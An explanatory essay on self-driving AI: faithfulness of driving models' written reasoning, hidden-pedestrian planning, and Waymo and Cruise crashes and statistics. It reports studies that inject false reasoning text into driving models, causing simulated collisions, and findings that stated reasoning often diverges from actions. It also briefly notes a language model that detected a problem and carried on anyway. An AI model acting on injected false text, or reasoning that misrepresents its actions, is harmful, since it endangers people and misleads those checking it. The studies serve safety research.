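Cummings wrote that self-driving cars weight their most recent actions heavily. The copying experiments support this claim for networks trained by imitation alone, more clearly than any comparable evidence supports it for language models. The ego-status results also support her warning that a system can predict the next movement well while making little use of the scene in front of it.

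Her stronger claim, that such systems cannot take account of the situation, does not hold even for SparseDrive, which responds mainly to the road users that matter. The claim is weaker still for a system trained in a closed loop, which can learn that braking prevents a collision if the simulator includes the hazard and penalizes the collision. Waymo and Tesla both use reinforcement learning, but these experiments tested research models and an open-source driver-assistance system, so they can't show how much causal confusion remains in either company's cars.

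## Whether a driving model's written reasoning guides the car

Some driving models write a sentence of reasoning before they plan a path. If a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian and the car then slows, concluding that the pedestrian was the cause assumes both that the car responded to the pedestrian, rather than to something that often appears with pedestrians, and that the sentence gives the actual reason it slowed. The model could brake for a pedestrian without using the sentence, or write a correct sentence and not slow down.

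### From images to a sentence and a path

Much of the research concerns Alpamayo, a family of driving vision-language-action models whose weights the chipmaker NVIDIA has released. In the design described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It then writes a short explanation, one token at a time, that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red.

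A second network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts with random numbers and turns them, over several steps, into values for acceleration and curvature, which the software converts into a path. To train it, developers mix a recorded value a with a random number ε:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t is between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded value). The network has to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded value. If ε is 0.5, a is −1.5 and t is one half, the network receives −0.5 and should output −2.

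The action expert can use everything the first network has processed, including the images and the sentence. The sentence can therefore affect the path, but the design doesn't require it to, because the action expert can also get information about the pedestrian from the images.

NVIDIA's paper on the first version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports that the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases than a comparison model that only planned paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The system also ran in real time on a test car, with a delay of 99 milliseconds. The gains in planning and simulation suggest that learning to reason improved the driving, but they don't show that the written sentence guides the car as it drives. They could also have occurred because training on explanations improved the network's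 internal representation of the scene.

Waymo gives a burning vehicle as an example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model. Another is a police officer waving traffic through a red light, since lidar can measure the officer's arm but not what the gesture means. A network that interprets the gesture correctly still has to pass that interpretation to the part of the system that steers the car.

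### Whether the car responds to what is in its way

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models respond to a hazard. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the vehicle would reach in half a second to two seconds. The two versions of each scene differed only in the object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for them came from the object.

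With a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 planned a collision-free path in 38 percent of cases. The paths it planned for the same scenes without the pedestrian would have avoided the pedestrian in only about 2 percent, so it clearly responded, but not enough. By the same comparison, Alpamayo 2 improved by less than half as much. Four other models, tested on a different set of scenes, barely responded to pedestrians, improving by about 2 percentage points at most.

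Few of these failures were physically unavoidable. At 30 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 17 meters in two seconds, and it can stop in a little over 4 meters with hard braking on a dry road. The results hardly changed when Theodoridis and colleagues excluded cases in which even hard braking could not have prevented a collision.

In most of the pedestrian scenes, both Alpamayo models mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but the paths they planned usually didn't include enough braking to do so. Inserted cars caused a different problem. Alpamayo 1.5 described them as stationary only a third of the time. It more often wrote that it should keep its distance, which would be sensible if the car ahead were moving.

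The research model ReCogDrive was among those that hardly reacted, so Theodoridis and colleagues used it to find out whether the model was failing to recognize objects or failing to brake for them. They left its vision-language network unchanged and trained only the part that produces the path, using scenes with objects in the way and scenes with the same objects off to the side. A model that braked for every inserted object would get the second group wrong, so that group served the same purpose as the gift-card version of the car wash question. After 276 training steps, putting an object in the way raised the share of safe plans by 41 points, compared with half a point before training. The gain was 28 points for animals, which the training had not included, and ordinary driving hardly changed.

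The unchanged network must already have contained much of the information that the path was blocked. The model had learned little about braking hard, which drivers rarely do in recordings. Reinforcement learning alone would probably have helped little, since it can reward a good maneuver only if the model sometimes tries it. When the team sampled 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes, the training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3 percent of the scenes.

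These were open-loop tests of a single plan. A real car replans many times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer, so the figures are not collision rates. The inserted objects were not fully realistic, though a standard object detector found them in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images.

### Questions about causes

Another way to test a model is to ask it which things in a scene matter. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, sorted the visible objects in recorded street scenes into three groups:

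- An *active* object is affecting the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different. A green light at a junction is an example.
- A *dormant* object isn't affecting the car but could do so within half a second by a single change of its own, like a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk.
- A *distractor* is visible but neither active nor dormant, like a car parked on the shoulder.

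A dormant object has to become relevant through its own action, so a parked van that hides a child could count as a distractor. The categories therefore cover only part of what a careful driver considers.

The team used these labels to build 7,285 questions that cover Pearl's three levels and the identification of causes. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best of the 13 models, with 70.6 percent correct. The best driving model got 69.3 percent, and guessing would get 45.8 percent. Four models scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 with 36.9 percent.

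A model can score below chance without having causes backwards, because Chembu and colleagues counted any answer their software could not read as wrong. They believe this is why the driving model ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong. Still, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, a model from the same family as Alpamayo's language component. The researchers suspect that rewarding agreement between reasoning and path tied Alpamayo's reasoning to ordinary driving, but they did not retrain any model to test this.

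Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to errors in the planned paths (r = −0.1). But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether the words any one model writes guide the path it plans.

The team tested that question more directly by asking models to plan a path for a changed scene, for example as if the light had been red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of cases. The small driving model WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately in 49 percent of cases.

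### Changing the words

The most direct test keeps the images fixed and changes the reasoning. Chembu and colleagues did this for one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They inserted five incompatible explanations, including one for emergency braking and others for a left or right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned almost the same path every time. Another driving model, OpenREAD, did too, as long as it had the camera images.

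At the Korean university KAIST, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5) in hundreds of recorded scenes. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision it stated. Since any new wording might shift the path a little, they compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

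effect = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

To give the effects a scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path, on average, 16 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Changing the stated decision moved it only 3 percent as far. These two models depend more on having some text than on its content.

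*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's self-driving laboratory, found the same for ORION in the driving simulator CARLA. Inserting text that ORION had once written before braking shortened its planned path by 0.44 meters on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and filling the text with the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made the car drive faster, at 8.2 meters per second instead of 6.5.

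In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) used recordings of rare situations such as accidents and road closures. They hid the reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, then scored the path from 0 to 10.

The table shows what these changes did to Alpamayo 1.5.

| Study | Images | Change to the reasoning | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 |
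|---|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | One recorded scene | Five contradictory explanations | Almost no change in path |
| Manalu and colleagues | Recorded events | Deleted | Path moved 0.005 m on average |
| Manalu and colleagues | Recorded events | Stated decision changed to a different one | Path moved 0.64 m on average, 2.1 m at its end |
| Wagner and colleagues | Recordings of rare situations | Hidden from the path generator | Score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 |
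| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated road | False report of a stopped car, repeated at every step | Car 20 m behind after 5.9 seconds |

### Why the results differ

In studies by Manalu and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, the meaning of the words in the reasoning affected Alpamayo 1.5 and had little or no systematic effect on ORION. Both studies also found that Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to meaning than Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo 1.5, the newer model, with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning and actions more consistent. Despite these similar findings, Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal.

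Whether the effect is weak also depends on the scale used to measure it. Changing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did, but blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the street. A two-meter change at the end of a path can determine whether the car stops before a crosswalk or on it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the images. Alpamayo learned from real streets, so it probably interprets CARLA's artificial ones less well and relies more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects they measured as an upper limit, though they expect effects in the same direction elsewhere. An empty road also gives the model little visual evidence against a false report of a stopped car.

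Another part comes from the effect building up over time. In a single plan, the false report shortened the distance covered in two seconds by only 0.39 meters. In the closed-loop test, the researchers inserted the report at every step, so each new plan began from a lower speed and the differences added up to 20 meters.

The effect also depends on the kind of edit. Deleting a true sentence changes little if the images already convey the same information, but a false sentence can pull the path away from what the images show. Theodoridis and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they swapped the reasoning between scenes with and without a hazard. Whether the hazard was visible made the biggest difference, but when it was, the matching reasoning made the path safer.

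The single scene from CausalDriveBench is harder to reconcile with the other results. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change in response to the inserted explanations, even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's past motion. The inserted text may not have reached the action expert the way the model's own sentence does, and one scene is not enough to show whether written reasoning guides the car.

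False reasoning can be dangerous in a model that acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It stopped for a stationary car every time, and without the false text it stopped for every obstacle. They point out a tradeoff for designers. When the written reasoning is closely linked to the car's path, it explains the car's behavior better, but mistakes in it can also affect braking.

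ORION is less exposed to such mistakes, and it can drive fairly well even though its explanations are unreliable. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classes ORION's reasoning as descriptive and lists its success rate on Bench2Drive's simulated tasks as 54.6 percent. SpaceDrive+, whose reasoning the survey classes as grounded in actions, succeeded 55.1 percent of the time. The two systems differ in other ways, but their similar scores are no evidence that a car needs accurate explanations to drive at this level.

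### When words and path agree

A driving model's written reasoning can match the car's path without guiding it. Of the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested, ORION had the most consistent agreement between stated intentions and speed near hazards. But its text and path both came from the same images, so they could agree without either affecting the other. Similarly, AutoVLA's path matched the direction in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes, yet changing the text had little effect on its path.

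Alpamayo 1.5 has nearly the opposite profile. Manalu and colleagues found that it went in the direction it stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. But they judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of where it started. On a road that bends right, a car that moves left within its lane may still end up to the right of its starting point, so this test probably understates the model's consistency.

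Wagner and colleagues found that every stated action matched the path in 16 percent of rare situations for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14 percent for Alpamayo 2. This standard is strict, since one mismatch among several steering and speed actions counts as a failure. Individual actions matched 61 percent of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56 percent for Alpamayo 2.

When a model's stated actions and planned path disagreed, the stated actions were usually better. Eight of the ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, scored higher when the researchers ignored the planned path and carried out the stated actions with a simple motion formula. The other two, both Alpamayo models, planned the best paths and scored lower when made to follow their stated actions.

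Manalu and colleagues used an erased-object test to check whether a driving model's written reasoning responds to the scene and whether it accurately describes the car's path. They removed an object that the reasoning had named, such as a truck blocking part of the lane, from the images and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, so it did depend on the scene, but the path did not always follow the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

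### Reasoning about what might have been

Some developers train models to reason about counterfactuals, such as what would have prevented an accident, in the hope that this will teach them about causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained small vision-language models on accident videos with and without counterfactual reasoning. The counterfactual training mostly made the models more cautious. On videos without an accident, one model's output was to slow or stop 69 percent of the time when trained with counterfactual reasoning and 25 percent when trained without it.

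Oh and Lee then hid parts of each scene to see what the decisions depended on. People changed their decision much more often when the cause of the accident was hidden than when something irrelevant was. The same model changed its decision about as often whatever was hidden, in 52 percent of cases for the cause, 55 percent for an irrelevant object and 52 percent for a patch of background.

Extra caution can look like better reasoning in tests that contain only dangerous scenes. These results show that writing about causes does not necessarily make a model attend to them. They come from models with at most 7 billion parameters that mainly chose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed, so they are weaker evidence about larger systems that plan a full path.

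### Checking the path against the words

A written plan may still be useful for safety if software can compare it with the path before the car moves. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) first judged whether the reasoning in 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 was true to the scene, safe and coherent. A third failed, usually because the reasoning described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases about staying in lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

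Of the 100 outputs with reliable reasoning, 26 had a path that did not carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27 percent), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3 percent). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning. It would be useful even if the written reasoning had no influence on the path, because a disagreement between two partly independent readings of the same scene can reveal a mistake in either one.

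An automatic check for mismatches must account for the shape of the road, because a path that follows a curve can look like a lane change. Yu and colleagues found that language models spotted mismatches better when given the path's position relative to the lane as well as its coordinates. The models' F₁ scores, which combine the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

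Even a perfect check of this kind would have caught only seven of the nine unsafe paths, and it would have flagged 19 safe ones too. It also can't detect errors when the model misreads the scene and the car then follows the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed unreliable reasoning by hand, which nobody can do while the car is moving.

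## How driving systems handle what they cannot see

A child hidden behind a van cannot appear in a driving model's written reasoning or on its planner's list of detected objects. Cummings counted such unobserved factors among the things these systems cannot understand. Engineers do have a mathematical method to account for hidden road users, but it is less clear how much cars on the road use it and how good their estimates are.

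### A probability for each hidden state

The method treats driving as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which the planner can't see the full state of the world. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, Bouton and Kochenderfer (2017) describe a planner that keeps a *belief state*, b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s of the surroundings. The planner then picks the action with the highest expected reward over time, given those probabilities. The ideal predictor described earlier also weighs hidden causes, but only to forecast what comes next.

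After the car takes an action a and its sensors return an observation o, the planner updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′, s, a) b(s)

T(s′, s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The sum projects the old belief forward in time, and the factor P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a child is behind a parked van and about to step out. The car moves forward until its sensors cover half of the places where the child could be, and they detect nobody. The chance of a hidden child is now (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98), or about 1 percent. If hitting the child counts as 1,000 units of harm and slowing down as 1, the car should still slow down even though its sensors have not detected a child, because the expected harm of continuing is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which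 is greater than 1.

A real street has too many possible states for an exact solution. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) lists common simplifications such as dividing positions and speeds into coarse steps, considering few actions and planning only a short time ahead. These simplifications can make a planner miss a risk that the full model would include. For example, a planner that looks two seconds ahead at 11 meters per second ignores everything more than 22 meters away.

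### Phantom pedestrians and speed limits

A simpler method is to add imaginary road users, often called phantoms, to places the sensors can't cover. In a patent for Waymo, Iglesias (2022) describes software that divides a crosswalk into segments, generates a set of possible hidden pedestrians, each with a segment and a speed, and then updates the set. The patent shows that Waymo has designed such a method, but not that its taxis use it.

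Phantoms can also set a speed limit. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes an earlier planner that estimates the risk from phantoms in hidden areas and converts it into a maximum speed. In the simplest version, the car must be able to stop before the nearest point where someone could appear. If that point is d meters ahead, the reaction time is t and the braking is a, the highest safe speed is

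v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 10 meters if it is traveling at no more than about 8.4 meters per second, or 30 kilometers per hour.

Suppose a child does appear 10 meters ahead. A car going 8 meters per second travels 4 meters before it starts to brake and another 5.3 while braking, so it stops after 9.3 meters. At 11 meters per second, it would need 5.5 + 10.1 = 15.6 meters. It has only 4.5 meters left when it starts to brake, so it hits the child at √(11² − 2 × 6 × 4.5), or about 8.2 meters per second. Even with no reaction time, the faster car would need 10.1 meters to stop. The outcome depends mostly on whether the car slowed down before anyone was visible.

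Applied strictly, the rule would make cars drive very slowly. Beside a row of parked cars, where someone could step out 2 meters ahead, it would limit a car to about 10 kilometers per hour. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a method that reduces this excess caution while still guaranteeing that the car avoids hidden road users. The software calculates where a hidden road user could be now, based on what the sensors have already covered. The planner then prepares for different things the car may see next, including nothing. The paper demonstrates the method in one simulated scenario. Any such guarantee depends on correct assumptions about how hidden road users can move.

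These methods suit a system with a separate planner. An end-to-end driving model has to learn similar caution from its training, and it may not even keep track of someone it has already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a scene in which SparseDrive, the planner from the causal-confusion audit, lost a road user as soon as another vehicle fully blocked the view, then planned a path that crossed the one the road user went on to take. The BeyondSight model, which keeps estimating where a hidden road user is, left more room. Papais also tested it on 600 samples in which moving, hidden road users came within 12 meters of the planned path over four seconds. The results suggested that such estimates help most when the hidden road users matter to the plan. The estimates do not help with a child whom the sensors have never detected.

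Language models with vision can learn to identify the hidden road users that matter. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) selected training scenes by measuring how much a planner's output changes when a road user is missing from its input. Small models trained on these scenes did better than much larger models without this training, so even a large model's general knowledge of streets was apparently not enough.

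### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was going 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

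The girl had minor injuries and walked to the curb. Police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. Using a computer model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late, because a careful driver would have slowed down for the school drop-off before the girl was visible. He wrote that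 a child appearing between stopped cars is not unusual there.

The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how slowly the car or a human driver would have had to be going to stop in time. Steady braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one going √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, in the same distance. With the braking and reaction time from the earlier example, Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies that its model human starts to brake about a third of a second later than the car did, and so would have had to be going about 13 mph to stop in time. Both estimates assume that the girl appeared at the same distance and moved in the same way. If they are roughly right, the dispute is about whether a careful person would have driven past that queue about 4 mph slower than the Waymo car did.

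Waymo's model tests reactions and gives no credit for slowing down in advance. The company's standard reference driver, which Koopman takes to be the basis of the comparison, is a person who never gets tired or distracted. Waymo (2022) said that no human driver performs at this level, which makes the model a demanding test of reactions. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, the Waymo system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent across 16 simulated conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes, compared with 84 percent for the reference driver.

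Researchers can model that kind of caution too. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates a human driver approaching a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The driver can speed up again once the view is clear. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference driver that, it says, can anticipate risks as well as react to them. Waymo thereby concedes part of Koopman's point, though its announcement doesn't apply the new model to Santa Monica.

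The car was already driving 8 mph below the speed limit, though Koopman's criticism suggests it was driving obliviously at the limit. But it had just made a turn and may still have been speeding up. Axios reported in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Cummings wanted Waymo to release the video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

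The public facts therefore don't show whether the system allowed for hidden children. Waymo could show this by comparing its cars' speeds on that block during drop-off and on a Sunday morning, with the same parked or queuing cars. If the speeds were the same, "no understanding of the context" would be a fair description of what went wrong. If the cars already slow down for drop-off, the question is whether they slow down enough.

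### Two Cruise crashes

Cummings's main examples come from Cruise, then Waymo's chief rival. In June 2022 one of its robotaxis began a left turn between two cars, braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. According to Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, drawing on a report by the safety expert Michael Woon, the system had predicted that an oncoming Prius in the right lane would turn right. That would have taken the Prius into the same street as the robotaxi, so waiting would have made sense. But the Prius was going too fast to turn. It went straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars.

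The system could not observe the other driver's intention, but it could observe evidence about it. Suppose the car's position in the right lane alone made a turn 80 percent likely. If a turn is physically impossible at the car's speed, then P(o | s′), the probability of observing that speed given that the car is about to turn, is zero, and the update reduces the 80 percent to zero. A physical limit on predicted turns would have fixed the prediction error. The planning was also at fault because the robotaxi stopped in about the worst place to be if the prediction was wrong.

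Cummings concluded that these systems lack judgment under uncertainty. That describes this car's behavior well, because the car relied entirely on one forecast. But the two faults are a more useful explanation, because engineers can use them to decide what to change, and they don't imply that every statistical system would do the same.

In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. Nothing relevant was hidden from the car's sensors, but Cruise said that its model had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that correctly detected the bus.

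A specific design fault explains this crash well. Estimating what is out of view is useful, as BeyondSight shows, but a direct measurement of a solid object should normally override the estimate. The skeptics' reading still has some merit. A person who had never seen an articulated bus would not drive into the back of one, because avoiding a large object doesn't require knowing what kind of bus it is. The Cruise system either lacked the general principle of avoiding large objects or, since its lidar had detected the bus, had that principle in one component and let another override it.

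Both explanations come mainly from Cummings, who was arguing for regulation. Her account of the bus crash, at least, is based on what Cruise itself said caused it.

### Phantom braking

In phantom braking, a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, which can cause the car behind to hit it. Cummings reported that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. A year later the German newspaper Handelsblatt counted 1,500 complaints of braking problems in Teslas. Cummings wrote that cars from many manufacturers had phantom braking and that the cause was still unknown. She suggested that a shadow might be enough to trigger it.

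A cautious car will sometimes brake unnecessarily. In the example of the rock and the paper bag, a collision counts as 1,000 units of harm and braking as 5, so a car should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 0.5 percent. At that threshold, 199 out of 200 stops would be unnecessary. Slowing down when unsure is also a common design choice. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, a 2023 commentary on a different Cruise crash, calls it obvious that a car's speed should fall as uncertainty rises.

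But the harm from braking also depends on the situation. If a car is following closely and might hit the one that brakes, the harm could be 50 units instead of 5, which raises the threshold for braking to 5 percent. A system that keeps the lower threshold will brake too readily in traffic. A system may also brake too readily because it badly overestimates the chance of an obstacle, or because its sensor can't distinguish a shadow from an object. Lidar can help with shadows, because a shadow on the road has no height.

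Complaints from drivers can't show which of these happened. A car that brakes for a shadow has misread a scene a person would find easy, so "no understanding" fits it better than the Cruise crashes. But the phrase doesn't distinguish between a poor estimate, a poorly chosen threshold and an inadequate sensor, and each needs a different repair.

### Knowing that an estimate is poor

All these calculations depend on the probabilities being about right. A system is *calibrated* if events it gives a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. If a calibrated system passes 10,000 parked vans and gives each a 0.1 percent chance of hiding a child who steps out, it should encounter about 10 such children. Chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15, so even 10,000 vans are too few to reliably distinguish a true rate of 0.1 percent from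 one of 0.15 percent.

Good calibration on average can also hide a serious error. Suppose the true chance is 0.91 percent for the one van in ten that stands near a school at drop-off time, and 0.01 percent for the others. A system that gives every van 0.1 percent is perfectly calibrated overall, but it underestimates the danger near schools by a factor of about nine. With the same trade-off as before, it would never slow down for a parked van, although it should near schools.

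Engineers can look for poor estimates by training several networks and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This method fails when the networks share a gap in their data. If none of them had learned about articulated buses, they might all agree on the wrong position for a bus's rear section. Waymo says its separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that risks a collision. This works best for hazards that the system has already detected.

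Cummings made the same complaint about language models. GPT-4's confidence was informative on exam questions, but further training made it less informative, as it did for the largest model in the September 2026 betting study. A model can also detect a problem and carry on anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did with SaliTrap's impossible requests.

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing is always the better choice. Developers can therefore encourage a model to decline by penalizing wrong answers during training, provided its confidence helps predict whether it is right.

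Driving systems have a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road. Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that, according to the company, the car identified the water as possibly too deep, slowed down and kept going. The system had estimated the danger. The fault was in how it turned that estimate into an action.

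A chatbot that declines to answer usually does little harm, but a car has no equally safe way to decline. Stopping may block an ambulance or, as in the Cruise left turn, put the car in another driver's path. A driverless car can instead ask for remote assistance. When traffic signals lose power, Waymo's cars normally treat the junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a law school research center, there can be more of these requests than remote staff can answer. The person may also be wrong. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, and the car then drove past a school bus with its stop arms out.

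## What the crash statistics and the failures on the road show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same five areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks. Together, these facts suggest that the cars handle most situations well but sometimes miss what a person would find obvious.

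### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences. The ranges account only for chance in Waymo's numbers and treat the human rates as exact. Chance matters most for the serious crashes. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would still have three or fewer about one time in 40, but even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the human figure.

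There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. A driver at an intersection has to work out who goes first and what the others will do, so this result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Cummings's claim. Avoiding some of these crashes may take little understanding, since a car that never runs a red light through inattention avoids many of them. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88.

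The human side of the comparison starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive, because people crash more often on dense city streets:

benchmark = Σ_g w_g r_g

Here w_g is the share of Waymo's miles in area g, and r_g is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs (invented figures). If people drive 30 percent of their miles downtown, their average is 2.2. If Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles there, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

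Waymo also adjusts the human injury figure for crashes not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing by 0.68 raises the figure from 4.2 to about 6.2. Waymo does not make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, which favors the human drivers in those rows.

Waymo's researchers published two studies using this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction has hardly changed since then, although the distance has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities.

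### A check from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

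Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. This difference probably explains why rear-end crashes fell least in Waymo's own figures, since a careful driver has limited control over the car behind.

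The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's is based on the streets its cars use. The IIHS approach may understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, where it found only 35 percent fewer crashes, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable could also be responsible.

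The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than Waymo's narrow ranges suggest, but there is little doubt that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The least favorable comparison uses Waymo's own figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and the lower human rate, and it still shows a reduction of about 47 percent.

### Empty cars, remote staff and company reports

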